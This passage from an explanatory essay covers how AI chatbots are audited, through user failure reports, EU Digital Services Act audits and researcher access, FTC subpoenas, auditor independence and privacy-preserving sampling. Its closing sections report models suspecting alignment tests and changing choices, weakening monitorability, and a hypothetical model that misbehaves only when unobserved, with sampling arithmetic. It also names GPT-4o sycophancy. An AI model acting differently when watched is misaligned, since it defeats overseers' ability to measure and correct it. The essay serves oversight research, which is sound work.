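*Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (Cabrera, Druck and colleagues, 2021) proposed a more organised version, in which users write a sentence about what went wrong and developers look for patterns across many reports. Developers need many reports because one wrong answer from an AI model may be a random error, whereas a single conventional bug report can be enough to fix a bug. The method was tested on a model that detects whether people in photographs are wearing glasses. The model was over 99% accurate, so its overall accuracy would have given its developers little reason to look further. Ten practitioners used the reports to find groups of pictures on which it might be failing, and retraining it with more pictures of those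 kinds improved it.

The public reaction to the GPT-4o update was a user audit of a chatbot. Chatbots are harder for users to audit than Twitter's cropping tool because everyone could see the same cropped picture, while a chatbot's replies are private and may depend on what it has stored about each person. If one person reports a disturbing answer and a hundred others ask the same question and get a sensible one, they may conclude that the first person made it up.

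Cabrera and colleagues found that their method works only where users can understand the input and see the output for themselves. Anyone can see whether a face has glasses, but the tenant could not see that her answer was wrong, so she had nothing to report. A user audit can be an external check, as when guests compared Booking.com's score with the marks they had entered, but it starts only if someone is surprised by a result.

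### What European law requires

Outside auditors usually need a company's consent to get deep access. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give some of this access.

Article 37 requires these companies to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor must be free of conflicts of interest and cannot have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months. The company must give the auditor the data it needs and answer its questions. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is not fully positive, the company has a month to adopt the recommended changes or explain why it won't. The company must also publish the report, though it can remove confidential information. The first reports appeared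 in late 2024.

These audits check whether a company has met its duties under the Act, such as assessing the risks its service creates and taking reasonable steps to reduce them. They do not check whether the service treats its users well. An auditor could find that a company has carefully assessed the risk to users' mental health even if the assessment relies on satisfaction ratings, and the audit would not make those ratings more reliable.

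Article 40 may do more to bring in new evidence. It gives researchers two kinds of access to data, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. Under Article 40(4), researchers vetted by regulators can request a company's internal data to study serious risks to society or test whether the company's remedies work. Under Article 40(12), other researchers, including those at nonprofits, can get data already publicly accessible on the service.

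Both routes started slowly. The detailed rules for vetted researchers took effect in October 2025, more than two years after the first large platforms came under the Act. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is now using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, take readers away from news sites.

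ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to come under these rules in its own right, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, published on 31 August 2026, gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply, so no audit under Article 37 is due yet. OpenAI will have to assess risks that include those to users' physical and mental well-being, which would cover much of the harm that users' ratings miss.

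The rules may cover only part of ChatGPT. The Commission classified it as a search engine because of a search feature with about 159 million users in the EU. Many conversations don't need a web search, including most of those about a quarrel or a frightening symptom. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess, but the Commission has not decided this. If the rules don't cover the chat function, an auditor might examine how ChatGPT cites news sites but not how it advises people about their relationships.

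Access to public data will also reveal less about a chatbot than about a social network. On X, researchers can collect posts and count likes without help. Almost nothing that ChatGPT writes to its users is public, so researchers studying how it responds to users will mostly need vetted access.

### Demands from the US Federal Trade Commission

The United States has no comparable law, but its consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), can order companies to hand over records. In October, CBS News (2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the FTC had confirmed sending such orders to Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar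 demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

A subpoena can uncover things that testing can't, such as a staff warning that managers overruled. If OpenAI's testers did discuss sycophancy on Slack before the GPT-4o launch, an investigator could ask for those messages. But the agency is looking for unfair or deceptive practices, not for failures in general. A company that honestly believed its A/B test may have deceived nobody, but its users would be no better off. Documents also record only what somebody at the company noticed. If nobody at Meta had read the chatbot's replies, there would have been no memo about goodbyes for an investigator to obtain.

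### Who pays the auditor and who edits the report

Under Article 37, the company being audited hires and pays the auditor. Accountants have long worked this way, and the Act limits the obvious conflicts by banning fees that depend on the result and requiring a change of auditor after ten years. But an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, add that AI auditing lacks the established standards and measures that financial auditors use, which makes leniency harder to detect.

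An auditor can refuse payment and still depend on the company for access. In autumn 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Few outsiders have had such close access to a leading AI company, though the study was not about user feedback. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. METR accepted no fee, only free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

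The agreement let Anthropic remove any non-public information from the published report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a plausible reason, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions. METR also kept the right to tell readers when its findings depended on missing evidence, and it included a table of what it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what kind of evidence is missing, but they cannot check whether METR interpreted it correctly. This matters because, according to METR, much of it had several plausible interpretations.

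METR has criticized Anthropic's risk reports despite this kind of cooperation. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey about model use. In November, METR agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. But METR considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

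A company can also decline to be tested. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that this was the first model Anthropic had released without giving it to the institute beforehand. Before publishing anything harsh, an auditor that depends on access the company grants voluntarily has to consider whether it will be invited back.

Random sampling also creates a privacy problem. To find about three cases of a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 conversations, an auditor has to read about 3,000 private conversations, and in nearly all of them nothing went wrong. Removing names does not help much when a conversation includes a lease with an address on it. An AI judge could read the sample on the company's servers and show the auditor only the suspicious conversations, but the audit would then miss whatever the judge missed. The auditor could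 estimate how much the judge misses by secretly adding conversations with known faults and counting how many it finds.

### Models that suspect a test

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* says the results of black-box audits are guaranteed to accurately reflect how a system behaves in practice. That claim was more reasonable in 2024 than it is now, because current models often suspect they are being tested.

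In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases in AISI's tests that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

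A model that identifies a situation as a likely test may still behave as usual. Auditors need to know how much this changes its behaviour, and there is less evidence about that. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema examines the figures Anthropic published for the same model. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity, and an AI judge concluded that in 43% of its audit transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and this influenced a real choice. For three earlier models the figure was between 32% and 36%. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no indication of how the model would have behaved otherwise. The choice might have been as harmless as mentioning that the scenario looked artificial.

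In the worst case, a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test. Suppose such a model misbehaves in 2% of ordinary conversations and suspects a test in 96% of an auditor's conversations. The auditor would then see the misbehaviour in 0.08% of conversations and, by the sampling formula, would need 3,744 conversations instead of 149.

Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for AI companies, argues that outside evaluators need deeper access for this reason, including white-box access, which lets them look for signs of suspicion that the model does not put into words. Apollo would itself benefit from such access, but Marks and colleagues' experiment gives the argument some support. Auditors can also avoid the problem by reading logs of real conversations, which record how the model behaved before the audit began. Logs are probably the better choice for finding failures that come from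 user feedback, because they also contain real users' messages, which a test can only imitate.

### What a company's own staff can do better

Outside auditors are slow. Cursor can release a new version of Composer every five hours, or about 1,750 versions a year, so an annual audit would describe a model that had been replaced long before. OpenAI began replacing the faulty GPT-4o update four days after its release, and no outside auditor could have negotiated access in that time. Verma and colleagues note that when an external audit happens after launch, the harm can continue before the findings are ready.

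A company's own staff have the logs and know how the product works. They can also run long randomised trials on the product, which outsiders usually can't, and they can fix the faults they find. Staff found most of the faults in Meta's, Cursor's and OpenAI's products, although public complaints helped at OpenAI.

According to Verma and colleagues, the public has little reason to trust these internal audits, partly because companies seldom publish the results and each company audits differently. The GPT-4o launch gives another reason for doubt, since the testers who felt something was wrong worked for the managers who overruled them.

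An outside auditor and the company's own team could divide some of the work. The auditor could pick the random numbers that decide which conversations the team pulls from its logs, and regrade a small share of them without seeing the team's verdicts. The team could still work quickly and most of the private conversations would stay inside the company, but the team could no longer choose which cases to examine.
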